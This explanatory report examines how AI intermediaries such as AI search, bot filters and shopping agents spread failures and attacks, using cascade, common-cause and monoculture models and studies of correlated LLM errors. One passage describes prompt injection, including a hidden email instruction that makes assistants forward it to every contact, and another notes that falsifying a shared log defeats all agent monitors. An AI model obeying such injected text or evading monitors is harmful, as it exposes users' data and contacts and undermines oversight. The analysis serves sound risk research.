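# How AI Intermediaries Can Spread Failures and Attacks Across the Digital Ecosystem

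## How AI systems come between people, services and machines

An AI intermediary is an AI system that passes information, access decisions or instructions between other parties. Examples include search engines that write answers from other people's web pages, filters that separate a website's human visitors from automated ones, and assistants that buy things from online shops. It is an open question whether such systems make the online world more fragile by allowing a fault or an attack at one of them to affect people and services that never interacted with that system.

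The online world is a digital ecosystem, which Schmitt (2025) defines in *Digital Ecosystems* as a network of people, organisations, devices and data services that are independent but rely on one another. Schmitt contrasts this with a platform ecosystem, such as an app store, which centres on one firm's product. No one owns or designed the online world as a whole.

Most of the newer intermediaries run on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It produces answers, summaries and computer code by making such predictions repeatedly. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools, such as opening web pages, sending messages or spending money. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, by the Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026), similarly distinguishes agentic systems, which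 take consequential actions, from other models, which only output predictions. An agent's wrong action can do harm directly, whereas a wrong prediction does none until somebody acts on it.

### Four positions

The most familiar AI intermediaries answer searches. When someone asks Google how long cooked rice keeps, for example, a language model writes the reply. *Explaining AI Mode* (Rijo, 2026) describes how AI Mode, Google's conversational search, breaks a question into many related searches, then writes one response with supporting links. Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) put AI Mode's audience at more than 1 billion people a month. PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* gives the company's figure for AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results, as more than 2.5 billion. Both figures include people who use the feature only once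 a month. AI Mode looks smaller when measured by searches, accounting for 6.8% of them in October 2026, according to data from the analytics firm Similarweb reported in *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* (Goodwin, 2026).

Filtering and delivering web traffic is less visible. A content delivery network is a company's worldwide set of computers that keep copies of a website's pages near its visitors, so that a reader in Lagos need not wait for a server in Oregon. Since the traffic passes through these computers anyway, they are a convenient place to turn some of it away. Most people have met the result: a page that asks them to wait while it checks that they are human. There is plenty to check. According to Tech Times' *Bot Traffic Passes Humans Online* (2026), the chief executive of Cloudflare, one of the largest delivery networks, put the automated share of requests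 for web content at 57.5% in June 2026. (Cloudflare sells protection against bots, so it has an interest in the number.)

Websites often get their bot filter along with their delivery network. *Detecting Bot Detection* (Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann, 2026) tested four kinds of automated browser on 10,000 popular websites. On Cloudflare's network, 37% of sites refused at least one of the four, compared with 26% on the network of its competitor Akamai. Among providers that do not switch bot detection on by default, the rate ranged from 0 to 16%. Commercial filters combine fixed rules with learned models that score each visitor, and the fixed rules account for many refusals. The study retested 798 sites that had refused only one browser, a version of Chromium that runs without a window, after removing the label that identifies it. Of the 784 sites that responded, 590 let it in. Checking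 a label does not require AI, so not every filter should be counted as an AI system.

A third kind of intermediary holds access to a service or decides whether to grant it. When a person clicks "allow" to let an assistant manage her calendar, the calendar service issues an access token, a digital key that lets one program act in another service without a password. The assistant, or anyone who steals the token, can then use her calendar until the token expires or somebody cancels it. Other intermediaries make the decisions, such as fraud-scoring software that approves or declines a card payment in the second after the buyer submits it.

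In the last position, an AI system coordinates other automated systems. An AI office assistant told to move a meeting has to check several calendars, book a room and write to a guest, each through a different program. Many agents connect to such programs through the Model Context Protocol, a standard from the AI company Anthropic that lets an agent find and use the tools an outside server offers.

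### One purchase, from question to parcel

A Pro subscriber in Ohio can ask ChatGPT to find and buy a quiet kettle for under $60, using a payment feature for agents that OpenAI began rolling out in November 2026.

Her agent first answers a search by reading product pages and reviews and proposing a kettle. Its choice is limited by the quality of the pages it found and of the model that read them.

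The agent next needs access to the shop's website. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says businesses must make sure they are not inadvertently blocking agents. That is not easy for a retailer that has spent years tuning its defences against automated checkout. *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a remedy in which the shop sets its content delivery network or firewall to recognise signed requests, which let a bot prove who it belongs to.

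The shop's checkout page may run code from outside companies that the shop's owner has never heard of. *Software Testing at the Network Layer* (2026) collects older measurements of how much websites rely on such suppliers. In one, 88.5% of 10,000 leading websites ran at least one script from an outside party. In another, about half of all websites displayed content that one of their suppliers had loaded from another supplier.

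The buyer then reviews the item, the total and the card, and approves the payment with her face or a fingerprint. The card network issues a payment token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, so that neither the agent nor the shop sees the real one. This differs from an access token, which stands in for a password. Fraud-scoring software then checks the order. OpenAI is working with four firms that make such software and with three payment providers, but as Pogorelec points out, the software may still block a legitimate purchase.

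Finally, the machines need matching details of the price, stock and address. In this case the agent uses the shop's existing checkout. Where both sides use a common protocol, fixed messages replace the web form. PPC Land dates one such protocol, the Universal Commerce Protocol, to January 2026 and names Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart as Google's partners in building it. Under it, Google sends the delivery address to the shop's server, which must return a standard error code if the shop cannot deliver there. A program relies on that code, whereas a human customer who got a strange refusal might telephone the shop.

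By the time the kettle ships, the order has relied on at least nine organisations: OpenAI, the shop, its delivery network, a supplier of outside scripts, a fraud-scoring firm, a payment provider, a card network, a bank and a parcel carrier. The buyer chose OpenAI and the bank, and approved the shop. Nearly all the others would have been involved if she had shopped without the agent. The agent adds one more company and a new kind of error, in which a filter or fraud system mistakes a legitimate agent for a fraudulent one.

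Few people shop this way yet. AI assistants account for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic. In an exercise, Visa sent 22 agents on 15 shopping trips each, and only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion (Wahba, 2026, *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*).

### Dependencies and failure domains

Each link in the kettle's chain is a dependency, meaning that one service needs another in order to work properly. If the shop can take money only through one payment provider, that provider is a single point of failure, a component whose failure stops everything that depends on it.

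How far the damage spreads depends on the failure domain, or blast radius, which is the set of services that one fault can bring down together. A fault in the shop's own stock database stops only that shop, but a fault in its delivery network can stop every shop on that network. Gundelach and colleagues looked up the internet addresses behind the million most popular domains and found that Cloudflare, one such network, held 40% of the address records they could match to an owner. One site can have several records, so this does not mean that a Cloudflare failure would take down 40% of the web.

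The tools that agents use show a similar concentration. In *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, Sohail (2026) tried to connect to 179 public servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol. Only 76 accepted a connection, and 65 of those were on Cloudflare's network. The sample is small and skewed, because 150 of the 179 addresses came from a directory whose working servers all ran on one hosting company's platform. Excluding that platform leaves 20 working servers, at least nine of which were also on Cloudflare. The concentration is therefore probably real, but the exact share is unreliable.

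A language model can create its own failure domain. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, describe one model underlying hundreds of applications, where a systematic error appears in hiring, lending and content moderation at once. Wide reliance on the same or very similar systems, which therefore share weaknesses, is called a monoculture. Nagaraj and Lee formally derive that adding more agents does not help if they all run on the same model. A shop that uses two delivery networks at least knows that it has two, but it can be hard to tell whether agents run on different models. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that once agents from many organisations deal with one another in the open, no deployer can observe how many of them share a model.

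### Three ways that trouble spreads

In a common-cause failure, several systems fail at once because they share a component, a supplier or a flaw. In 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. They crashed because they had all received the same update, not because the failure spread from one computer to another. RUSI's *Mass Criticality*, a commentary by Aybars Tuncdogan for the British defence think tank, notes that Linux machines kept running that day, while earlier in the year a different fault in the same product had affected some Linux servers but not Windows.

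A cascade is a sequence of failures in which each failed system overloads or disables the next. The standard example is the power grid. Dobson's *Analysis of Cascading Infrastructure Failures* explains that the loss of a limited number of components can lead to a widespread blackout, which can then disrupt transport, communications and water supply. Each failure weakens the remaining system and makes another failure more likely. The same thing happens online when one of two payment servers fails and the other then fails under the full load.

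Contagion is the spread of a compromise or a behaviour that copies itself from one system to another, as computer viruses do. Among AI agents, it would probably spread through prompt injection, in which an AI system wrongly treats text placed in material it reads as an instruction. This works because a language model receives its user's request and the material to be worked on as one run of text, with no reliable barrier between them. The injected text can be in a web page or an email. Sohail explains that it can also be in a tool's description, so an agent reads it just by listing what a server offers, and may then leak data or use tools without permission.

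A prompt injection attack on one AI agent can spread to others if the agent passes on the injected text. For example, an email could contain a hidden instruction for any assistant that reads it to forward the message to everyone in the user's address book. If the recipients' assistants also obey, the message keeps spreading without further effort from the attacker, even if none of the machines has a conventional software flaw.

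Real incidents tend to combine these types of failure. On 5 December 2025, less than three weeks after a larger outage at the same company, a fault at Cloudflare affected about 28% of its traffic and took down services including Shopify, Zoom and LinkedIn. The incident began with a critical flaw in React, a toolkit that many websites use to build their pages. Developers usually fix such flaws with a patch, a change that repairs software already in use. Patches take time to reach every site, so Cloudflare rushed out an emergency measure of its own, which triggered an unnoticed bug in its software. This was a cascade, though an unusual one because the attempted repair caused the outage. For the websites that went down, it was also a common-cause failure, because they all relied on the same supplier.

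CrowdStrike's update and the December outage are relevant here because AI intermediaries run on the same networks and receive updates in the same way. AI had no proven part in either incident, so neither is evidence against it. An incident that an AI system caused or contributed to would be a different kind of evidence.

### What fragility means

A system is fragile when an initial fault causes disproportionate damage. Drawing on the study of complex systems, Hacker and colleagues explain that a small disturbance can grow into a very large one when parts are tightly coupled, meaning that each reacts immediately to its neighbours.

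A system can become more fragile even as its parts break less often. This trade-off is common. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 10,000 shops each run their own server, and each server is down for ten hours a year at random times. If all the shops move to one delivery network that fails once every three years, for three hours, the average downtime falls to one hour per shop per year. But the system is now more fragile, because a single fault closes all 10,000 shops at once, and a customer who finds one shut cannot go to another.

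Showing that AI makes the ecosystem more fragile requires evidence that a given fault now spreads further than it would have without the AI system in between. Neither a good uptime record nor a list of AI errors settles this, because neither measures how far a fault spreads. An AI intermediary that makes small, unrelated errors every day may be only a nuisance.

Each kind of evidence on how AI intermediaries spread failures and attacks has limits. Mathematical models give exact answers about simplified networks. Tests of AI models and experiments with agents can isolate a cause, but under conditions milder or harsher than those of real use. Audits of AI search record only what a system did during the weeks of the audit. Reports on outages and breaches describe real events, but the company that failed often writes them, and they seldom include near misses. Maps of dependencies show the links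 visible from outside and miss private contracts. Expert assessments can cover what nobody has measured, but they rest on judgement.

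## Mathematical models of cascading and shared failure

A company that depends on one AI provider can protect itself by signing up with two more and switching to another when one fails. How much this helps depends mostly on what the three providers have in common.

### Shared causes

Suppose each of three providers is unavailable 0.5% of the time, which is about 44 hours a year. If their outages are independent, the probability that all three are down at a given moment is 0.005 × 0.005 × 0.005, or one in 8 million, which is about 4 seconds a year.

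Now suppose that a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from a cause that takes down all three together. This shared downtime is 0.05% of the year, or about 4.4 hours. Each provider is as reliable as before, but the company has no AI at all for 4,000 times as long. Adding a fourth provider with the same weakness would not reduce the 4.4 hours. Even if only 1% of each provider's downtime were shared, the company would still have no AI for about 26 minutes a year.

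In the beta-factor model, beta is the fraction of failures that have a shared cause. According to O'Reilly's textbook *Risk Assessment*, the IEC 61508 standard suggests the model for calculating how often a safety system will fail when needed. Its main simplification, which PTC's *Beta Factor Model* spells out, is that a shared cause always makes every component in the group fail.

Real shared failures are often partial. The nuclear industry has the best records of them. The counts in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) add up to 405 shared-cause events at US plants between 1997 and 2020, of which only 69 were complete failures. Analysts therefore prefer to estimate separately how often a failure disables exactly two components, exactly three, and so on. For one group of pumps, about 1.1% of failures involved two pumps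 at once, but the figure was 3.5% among failures with an environmental cause, such as heat or debris, a difference that a single beta would not show.

Many shared causes could make AI providers fail at the same time. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, point out that three cloud companies supply roughly 60% of the computing, storage and networking that agents run on. They also list attacks that work on every model and flaws in protocols that nearly everyone uses. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages on 3 September 2026, although Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) found no public confirmation of a common cause.

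Ma and colleagues recommend modelling a known dependency explicitly, as a link between the parts. If two AI companies are known to rent the same data centre, for example, the model would include that link rather than count it in beta. Beta covers the causes that nobody has thought to list, which makes it hard to estimate for a young industry. The value of one tenth in the example above is an assumption.

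### Overload

Providers with nothing else in common can still cause each other to fail if they serve the same customers. Suppose n equal providers share the demand and one fails. If its customers move evenly to the others, each remaining provider has to carry n/(n − 1) times its normal load.

If one of three equally loaded providers fails and its load is split evenly between the other two, each must carry 1.5 times its normal load. With 30% spare capacity, each can carry only 1.3 times its normal load, so both fail as well, and customers lose service from all three providers because of a fault in one.

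Adding providers helps here, unlike when failures share a cause. If one of four providers fails, each survivor must carry 1.33 times its normal load, which is still slightly too much for 30% spare capacity. With five providers, each survivor must carry only 1.25 times its normal load, which is within capacity. But if two of the five fail together, the load rises to 1.67 times normal and the other three fail too.

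The size of the provider that fails also matters. Suppose three providers hold 50%, 30% and 20% of the market, and each can handle 30% more than its current load. The other two can absorb the loss of the smallest, which raises their load by a quarter, but not the loss of the largest, which doubles it.

All of this assumes that the surviving providers accept every request, but they can refuse some. In the example with three equal providers, the two survivors can serve about 87% of the total demand. If they turn away the remaining 13% in time, neither fails. Providers can reduce the load by limiting how many requests each customer can send, or by switching to smaller models that need less computing. Trout and colleagues count both measures among the best current defences, but note that they exist mainly to manage load for individual organisations.

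The overload model fits AI providers fairly well. According to Trout and colleagues, most application developers keep a standby with a second provider, so they can switch within seconds. This protects any one developer well, but if thousands of applications switch in the same minute, they overload the standby provider, and a developer has no easy way to check how much spare capacity it has.

### Networks that depend on each other

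A failure can also spread without any overload, when a service stops because something it needs has stopped. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) analyses two networks that depend on each other, using the example of a power grid and the computer network that controls it. The computers need electricity from the power stations, which need instructions from the computers.

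Each network has many nodes (the stations or the computers) with random links between them. Every node has one partner in the other network. A node works only if its partner works and it belongs to the largest connected cluster in its own network. A power station disconnected from the main grid therefore counts as failed, even if nothing is wrong with the station itself.

Suppose that a random 39% of the power stations fail. Their partner computers lose power and stop. The failures also cut off some small groups of stations from the grid's main cluster, so those stations and their partner computers stop too. Losing these computers breaks up the computer network. Computers outside its main cluster stop, the stations that relied on them fail, and the grid breaks up further. The cascade continues until a round causes no new failures or nothing is left.

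An equation gives the outcome. Let p be the fraction of nodes that survive the initial failure, k the average number of links per node, and P the fraction still working at the end. In a single network, a surviving node works if at least one of its links leads to the working cluster. The number of such links varies at random around an average of kP, and the probability of having none is e^(−kP). So:

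P = p(1 − e^(−kP))

P stands on both sides because whether a node works depends on whether its neighbours do. When there are two networks, the partner has to meet the same condition in its own network, so the bracket appears twice:

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))²

Both equations always have the solution P = 0, which means total collapse. The networks survive only if there is another solution. A single network has one whenever p is greater than 1/k. For two networks with the same average number of links, Buldyrev and colleagues calculate that p must be at least 2.4554/k. With an average of four links per node, a single network keeps a main cluster until 75% of its nodes have failed, while the pair keeps one only until about 39% have.

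The way they collapse is different as well. Solving the equations for four links per node gives these results:

| Nodes that fail at the start | Still working at the end, single network | Still working at the end, two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |

The single network shrinks gradually, while the pair loses everything between one row and the next. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review, also describes isolated networks as breaking down continuously and interdependent ones abruptly. Abrupt breakdown makes it hard to learn from small failures, because a system's survival of a 38% loss reveals little about what losing one more percentage point will do.

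The early course of a collapse is also a poor guide to how it will end. After an initial loss of 39%, the share of nodes still working falls in successive rounds to 54%, 45%, 41%, 39%, 37% and 36%. The losses shrink over these rounds, but later they grow again until no working nodes remain. Very close to the threshold, the outcome depends on chance. In Buldyrev and colleagues' simulations with 128,000 nodes per network, some runs stabilized while others with the same settings collapsed completely.

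They also found that hubs, the nodes with very many links, help a single network withstand random failures but can make a pair of interdependent networks more fragile. In a single network with a few big hubs, a random failure will probably miss them. In a pair of networks, a hub can fail if its poorly connected partner in the other network fails. And if the average number of links stays the same, more hubs mean more nodes with only one or two links, which are easy to cut off.

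This mathematical model requires dependence in both directions, but most AI dependencies run one way. A shop's chatbot stops if the AI model behind it stops, but the AI model does not depend on the shop. Loops could exist. For example, a cloud company might use an AI agent to repair the same data centres the agent runs in. Nobody has shown that such loops are common enough to cause an abrupt collapse.

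The rule about the main cluster makes sense for a power grid, but it also fits online services poorly, because a service usually needs a few particular suppliers, not a connection to the largest group of other services. Many services can also keep working, if less well, without a partner. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), a lecture, covers this partial interdependence. Nodes that need no partner slow the cascade, because damage in the other network cannot reach them directly. The model is better read as a warning about two-way dependence than as an estimate of how much of the internet must fail before the rest does.

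### Why adding systems stops helping

Many AI errors are a matter of degree. For example, a fraud filter can be slightly too strict one day and slightly too lenient the next. When a bank or regulator looks at many such filters together, it hopes their errors will cancel out.

Suppose there are n systems whose errors all have the same variance, σ², and any two of which have a correlation of r. (Variance measures how widely the errors scatter, and a correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, while 1 means they move in lockstep.) The variance of the average error is:

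σ²[r + (1 − r)/n]

As n grows, the second term in the bracket shrinks towards zero but the first stays the same, so the variance can never fall below rσ².

The variance approaches its floor quickly as systems are added. If r is 0.3, averaging ten systems cuts the variance to 37% of its original value, and averaging a hundred cuts it to 30.7%. Adding more systems barely reduces it further. If the errors were unrelated, ten systems would cut the variance to 10% and a hundred to 1%. A hundred systems with a correlation of 0.3 therefore reduce the variance about as much as three independent ones.

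Nagaraj and Lee apply this formula to the programs that monitor AI agents. If four monitors read the same activity log, a fifth that reads it too adds almost no protection, because anyone who falsifies the log defeats all five. A monitor that reads different data would help more, even if it were less accurate.

This model does not require specifying a network or assuming how a fault spreads, so it fits almost any group of AI systems. But variance describes ordinary scatter and is a poor guide to rare disasters. Two groups of systems can have the same variance even though one occasionally fails all at once and the other never does.

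### Agents that share a model

Nagaraj and Lee's monograph on AI agents in finance measures risk by expected shortfall, here the average loss across the worst 5% of cases.

In the basic example, each agent independently causes a random amount of harm, averaging 0.15 units. A shock that hits every agent on the same model, such as a bad update, has a 3% chance of occurring and adds 1 unit to each agent's harm. The expected harm per agent is therefore 0.18. But the shock occurs in three-fifths of the worst 5% of cases, so the average harm per agent in those cases is 0.6 + 0.15, or 0.75. Adding agents does not bring this average down, and it was 0.752 in a simulation with 2,048 agents. Without the shared shock, it would have fallen towards 0.15 as agents were added.

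Another of their simulations measures the effect in dollars. A single agent would need $2,245 to cover its bad outcomes at the 99% level. In a group of 256, each agent would need $153 if the agents are independent, but $782 if they share a model.

Agents on a shared model still get some benefit from diversification, although the monograph describes them as getting none. Its own figures show this, since $782 is about a third of $2,245. Pooling removes the risk specific to each agent but not the risk they share, which is why the large group on one model costs five times as much per agent as the independent group.

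The floor is harder to lower when the harm is irreversible, as when an agent sends money that nobody can recover. Nagaraj and Lee show that reviewing actions afterwards does not lower it. It falls only if the agents cannot take the action, or if fewer of them are exposed to the shared shock. In their example, the floor is 0.304 when every agent is exposed, and halving the exposed share lowers it to 0.157. Review has no effect here because the model assumes it comes too late to stop the action. If a bank can hold a payment for an hour, the payment becomes reversible and review works.

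Using different models does not remove every shared risk either, because agents read each other's output and may copy each other's behaviour. Nagaraj and Lee use λ to represent how much of the other agents' average behaviour each agent reproduces in its own. Copying multiplies the total effect of any shock by 1/(1 − λ), so the effect doubles at λ = 0.5. When λ is constant, copying amplifies a shared shock but does not create one in a large group.

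Agents that have no model or tool in common can still fail together if they copy each other more under stress. In one example of this, λ is 0.1 in normal times but jumps to 0.6 during the 3% of the time when conditions are bad. The expected harm is 0.173, while the average over the worst 5% of cases is 0.292. The agents fail together because they all start following the crowd at the same moment, so a company that had bought from several AI providers would still have this problem.

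Whether real agents behave like this is unknown. Nagaraj and Lee call it a conjecture, and cite an earlier experiment by Hansen and Lee that is mildly reassuring. In a trading game, language models followed their own information 61 to 97% of the time, compared with 46 to 51% for financial professionals. But agents told to maximise profit began to follow the crowd when doing so was profitable, so their tendency to follow it depends partly on their instructions. The experiment did not test agents under stress.

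The monograph also covers deliberate attacks. Bad updates happen at random regardless of how many users a model has, but attackers choose their targets, and a flaw in a model that runs a million agents is worth more to them than a flaw in one that runs a thousand. If both flaws are equally hard to find, the more popular model attracts more effort. The floor therefore rises as the group grows, whereas for accidents it stays the same. Each company also has too little reason to spend on prevention, because others get part of the benefit.

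Nagaraj and Lee chose all these parameters to illustrate the mathematics and did not estimate them from real deployments, so the figures of 0.75 and $782 are not forecasts.

### Objections

Real networks are not random. Engineers put backup power in important data centres and give important services more than one supplier, whereas Buldyrev and colleagues pair nodes at random. Nagaraj and Lee also use random networks to model contagion between agents. They acknowledge that the exact threshold depends on this choice, but they expect other networks to have some threshold too.

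Dropping the assumption does not always make networks look safer. In practice, one supplier's fault can remove a large block of services at once, so losing many nodes is more likely than it seems in the model, where 39% have to fail independently of one another. Real networks may be better protected than random ones against scattered failures but worse protected against the failure of a single big supplier.

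The mathematical models also leave out the operators, who reroute traffic, undo updates and switch to backups when something breaks. Trout and colleagues add that AI providers run several families of AI models that fail in different ways, so one bad model need not take down a provider's whole service. This is probably the best reason not to take the collapse in the table literally.

But intervention has to be fast enough. Nagaraj and Lee consider a trading agent that is building up a position and will breach its limit in 20 seconds. A monitor that checks the agent every tenth of a second needs about 3.5 seconds on average to confirm a problem, which leaves time to stop it. By the same formula, a monitor that checks every 30 seconds needs more than 17 minutes. Human operators can therefore do a lot about a cascade that takes hours, but very little about the cascades AI agents tend to produce,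 which take seconds.

Links can help recovery as well as spread damage, so a model that includes only the harm will overstate the danger. In the interdependent-network model, a link to a partner can only bring a node down. A link to a standby provider can instead keep a node running, at least until the standby overloads. Concentration can also help recovery, because when a few companies host the models that everyone uses, one repair can reach every customer within hours. Trout and colleagues report that researchers have already found flaws of this kind and that rapid repairs followed. They think fast patching is an underrated protection, since much of the technology changes every few months and old weaknesses have little time to build up.

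The most serious objection to these mathematical models is that hardly anyone has measured their inputs. Beta, spare capacity, the share of agents exposed to one AI model and the tendency to copy others all have large effects on the results. Trout and colleagues say that three companies supply the AI models behind more than 80% of deployments, yet the same report lists the share of agents that rely on those companies among the things nobody systematically tracks. A market-share estimate is a reasonable start, but it does not show which agents would fail together.

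Waiting for more data may not solve this. Nagaraj and Lee note that a whole group of agents may have failed together once in its history, or never. They also explain that when many agents do fail together, the total damage does not show whether they shared a flaw, infected one another or copied one another. The distinction matters because buying different models helps against a shared flaw but not against copying.

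The risk of shared-cause failures is hard to estimate even in the nuclear industry, where US regulators update the estimates every five years from a dedicated database. Ma and colleagues report that shared-cause events fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about 3 a year in 2017–2020. This decline is good for safety but makes the remaining risk harder to estimate. AI has no comparable record. The correlation between models' errors is easier to study, because researchers can give many models the same questions and count how often the models get the same ones wrong.

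## Tests of whether different AI models make the same mistakes

A company that asks three AI models the same question and accepts the majority answer will accept a wrong answer whenever two of them make the same mistake. How often that happens depends on how alike the models are. Computer security experts debated a similar issue about operating systems more than twenty years ago.

### The argument over software monoculture

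In 2002, Microsoft Windows had about 94% of the US consumer market for operating systems. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argued that this dominance was itself a security risk. Worms such as Slammer spread quickly because each new computer they reached nearly always had the same flaws as the last. Spare machines with the same flaws were no defence, because an attack could reach them too.

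Two years later, Geer's *monoculture on the back of the envelope* calculated what this could mean for a single firm. Suppose that an infection on one computer spreads to all the others. If each of y employees has a probability x of bringing in an infection, the probability that all the firm's computers are infected is 1 − (1 − x)^y. With 5,000 employees, this probability passes one half when x reaches about 1 in 7,200.

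*The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010) argues that the 2003 report, which Schneier co-wrote, had three flaws in its argument. First, computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, settings and updates. The Storm worm, for example, infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Second, diversity is expensive, and one system that experts have secured can be safer than two that nobody has mastered. Third, two systems are little better than one. Diversity protects South America's potatoes from blight because there are hundreds of varieties.

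The risk of using identical systems also depends on the kind of attack. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Fred Schneider, 2008) reports on a workshop for the US Air Force that favoured identical desktop computers because experts could set up one configuration carefully. But identical machines make a flaw in the software itself more dangerous. The workshop's remedy was artificial diversity, in which each computer randomly rearranges a program's layout in memory, so an attack that works on one machine usually only crashes the program on the next.

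### Better for each user, worse for all

This debate was about attacks, but *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared tool can do harm even when nobody attacks it and nothing unusual happens. In the paper's example, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool of applicants. Each can rely on its own recruiter or buy a ranking from a software company. The software is more accurate than a recruiter, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest applicant on its list who is still available.

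Suppose there are three applicants, worth 3, 2 and 1 points to either firm. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's models, each pair of applicants in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. Let the factor be 2 for the recruiters and 2.2 for the software. A recruiter then puts the best applicant first 57% of the time, and the software does so 60% of the time. The average value of each firm's hire works out as follows:

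| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Both use recruiters | 2.241 | 2.241 |
| A buys the software, B uses a recruiter | 2.282 | 2.227 |
| Both buy the software | 2.239 | 2.239 |

Each firm does better by buying the software, whatever the other firm does. It gets 2.282 instead of 2.241 if the other firm uses a recruiter, and 2.239 instead of 2.227 if the other firm uses the software. So both firms buy it, and both end up slightly worse off than if neither had. If one firm's recruiter overlooks the best applicant, the other firm's recruiter may still notice her, but the software makes the same mistake at both firms. She ends up with no job 12.4% of the time when both firms use the software, compared with 11.6% when both use recruiters.

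The firms lose only about 0.1%. The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples are also fairly small. With three firms and four applicants, the average value of a hire falls from 0.552 to 0.551, and in another case the total falls by about 4%. Under some assumptions about ranking errors, sharing does no harm.

In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove that firms that choose selfishly still get at least half of the best achievable total value, provided no applicant has negative value and every source of advice is more likely to put two applicants in the right order than the wrong one. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that a shared tool could combine several algorithms. In its simulations, this did slightly better than giving each firm a separate algorithm, and a single shared algorithm was further behind.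 But combining algorithms helps only if they make different mistakes.

### How often models choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models make different mistakes. They took the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. Counting all matching answers would be misleading, because two good models agree on most questions by being right. On a question with four options, two models that picked at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time.

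The study used answers from two public leaderboards. On Stanford's Helm, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. On average, a pair of models gave the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions that both got wrong. The other leaderboard, from the AI company Hugging Face, had 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options. Pairs there agreed on 42% of shared errors on average, compared with 12.7% expected by chance. Every pair on the Hugging Face leaderboard agreed more often than chance, as did 97.5% of pairs on Helm.

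The third test was closer to real use. Twenty models rated how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions, a total of 1,800 pairs. The researchers rated 450 of these pairs themselves and counted the difference between a model's rating and their own as the model's error. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these errors had a correlation of about 0.65. Part of this correlation may come from the human ratings, because if a person rates a CV too harshly, every model looks too generous.

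Models from the same company agreed more often on the leaderboards, and so did models with the same underlying architecture on the Hugging Face board, the only one with architecture data. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. According to the regression on the Helm data, when two models of average accuracy from different companies both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. For two models that are each one standard deviation above average accuracy, the figure is about 74%. Since buyers mostly want accurate models, competition between AI companies may do little to make models more diverse.

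Using one model to check another is less reliable when the two share errors. A model grading answers will accept a wrong one if it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that models used as graders overrated models less accurate than themselves.

They also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen model. About 20% of the applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings had been random. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably bad fits for the job, so not all of these rejections were errors. In another simulation, firms hired better people with the latest model from each AI company than with models picked at random. The latest models made more similar mistakes, but their greater accuracy outweighed this.

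### Later tests

These models are now old. The CV test, for example, used GPT-4o mini and a version of Claude from October 2024. Later studies also mostly find strong similarities, but they measure different things.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found that one group of frontier models deviated from the expected answers in very similar ways across 62 tasks, with an average correlation of 0.90 before adjusting for task difficulty. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested models from four families on questions about 300 writing systems and found that they erred in nearly the same directions. The paper attributes this to the web text that all four families were trained on. This is plausible, but the comparison included no model trained on different data, so it cannot rule out other causes.

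*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a study by Josef Chen on how shared failures limit the gains from combining 67 frontier models. It also cites *Nine judges, two effective votes*, a study of panels of AI judges. By the variance formula in the previous section, nine judges are equivalent to two independent ones if their errors correlate at about 0.44.

*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) reports a contrary result. Ali searched the answers of 24 models for groups of questions that tend to be answered right or wrong together, as they should be if they depend on the same missing knowledge. Apart from some models being better overall, the clearest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, this pattern followed the letter rather than the question, and it depended on a single small model.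 Ali found little other structure. Multiple-choice tests can therefore create similarities unrelated to what the models know.

### Forecasts, and whether people copy them

Forecasts avoid the problem of answer letters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Each model estimated the probability of a yes. Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so a forecast of 70% for an event that did not happen has an error of 0.7.

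The correlation between two models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 across the three pairs and averaged 0.77. Leaving out 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training barely changed these figures. By the variance formula, three forecasters with that average correlation are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, although Spiro puts the figure at 1.3. All three models also overestimated how often the answer would be yes.

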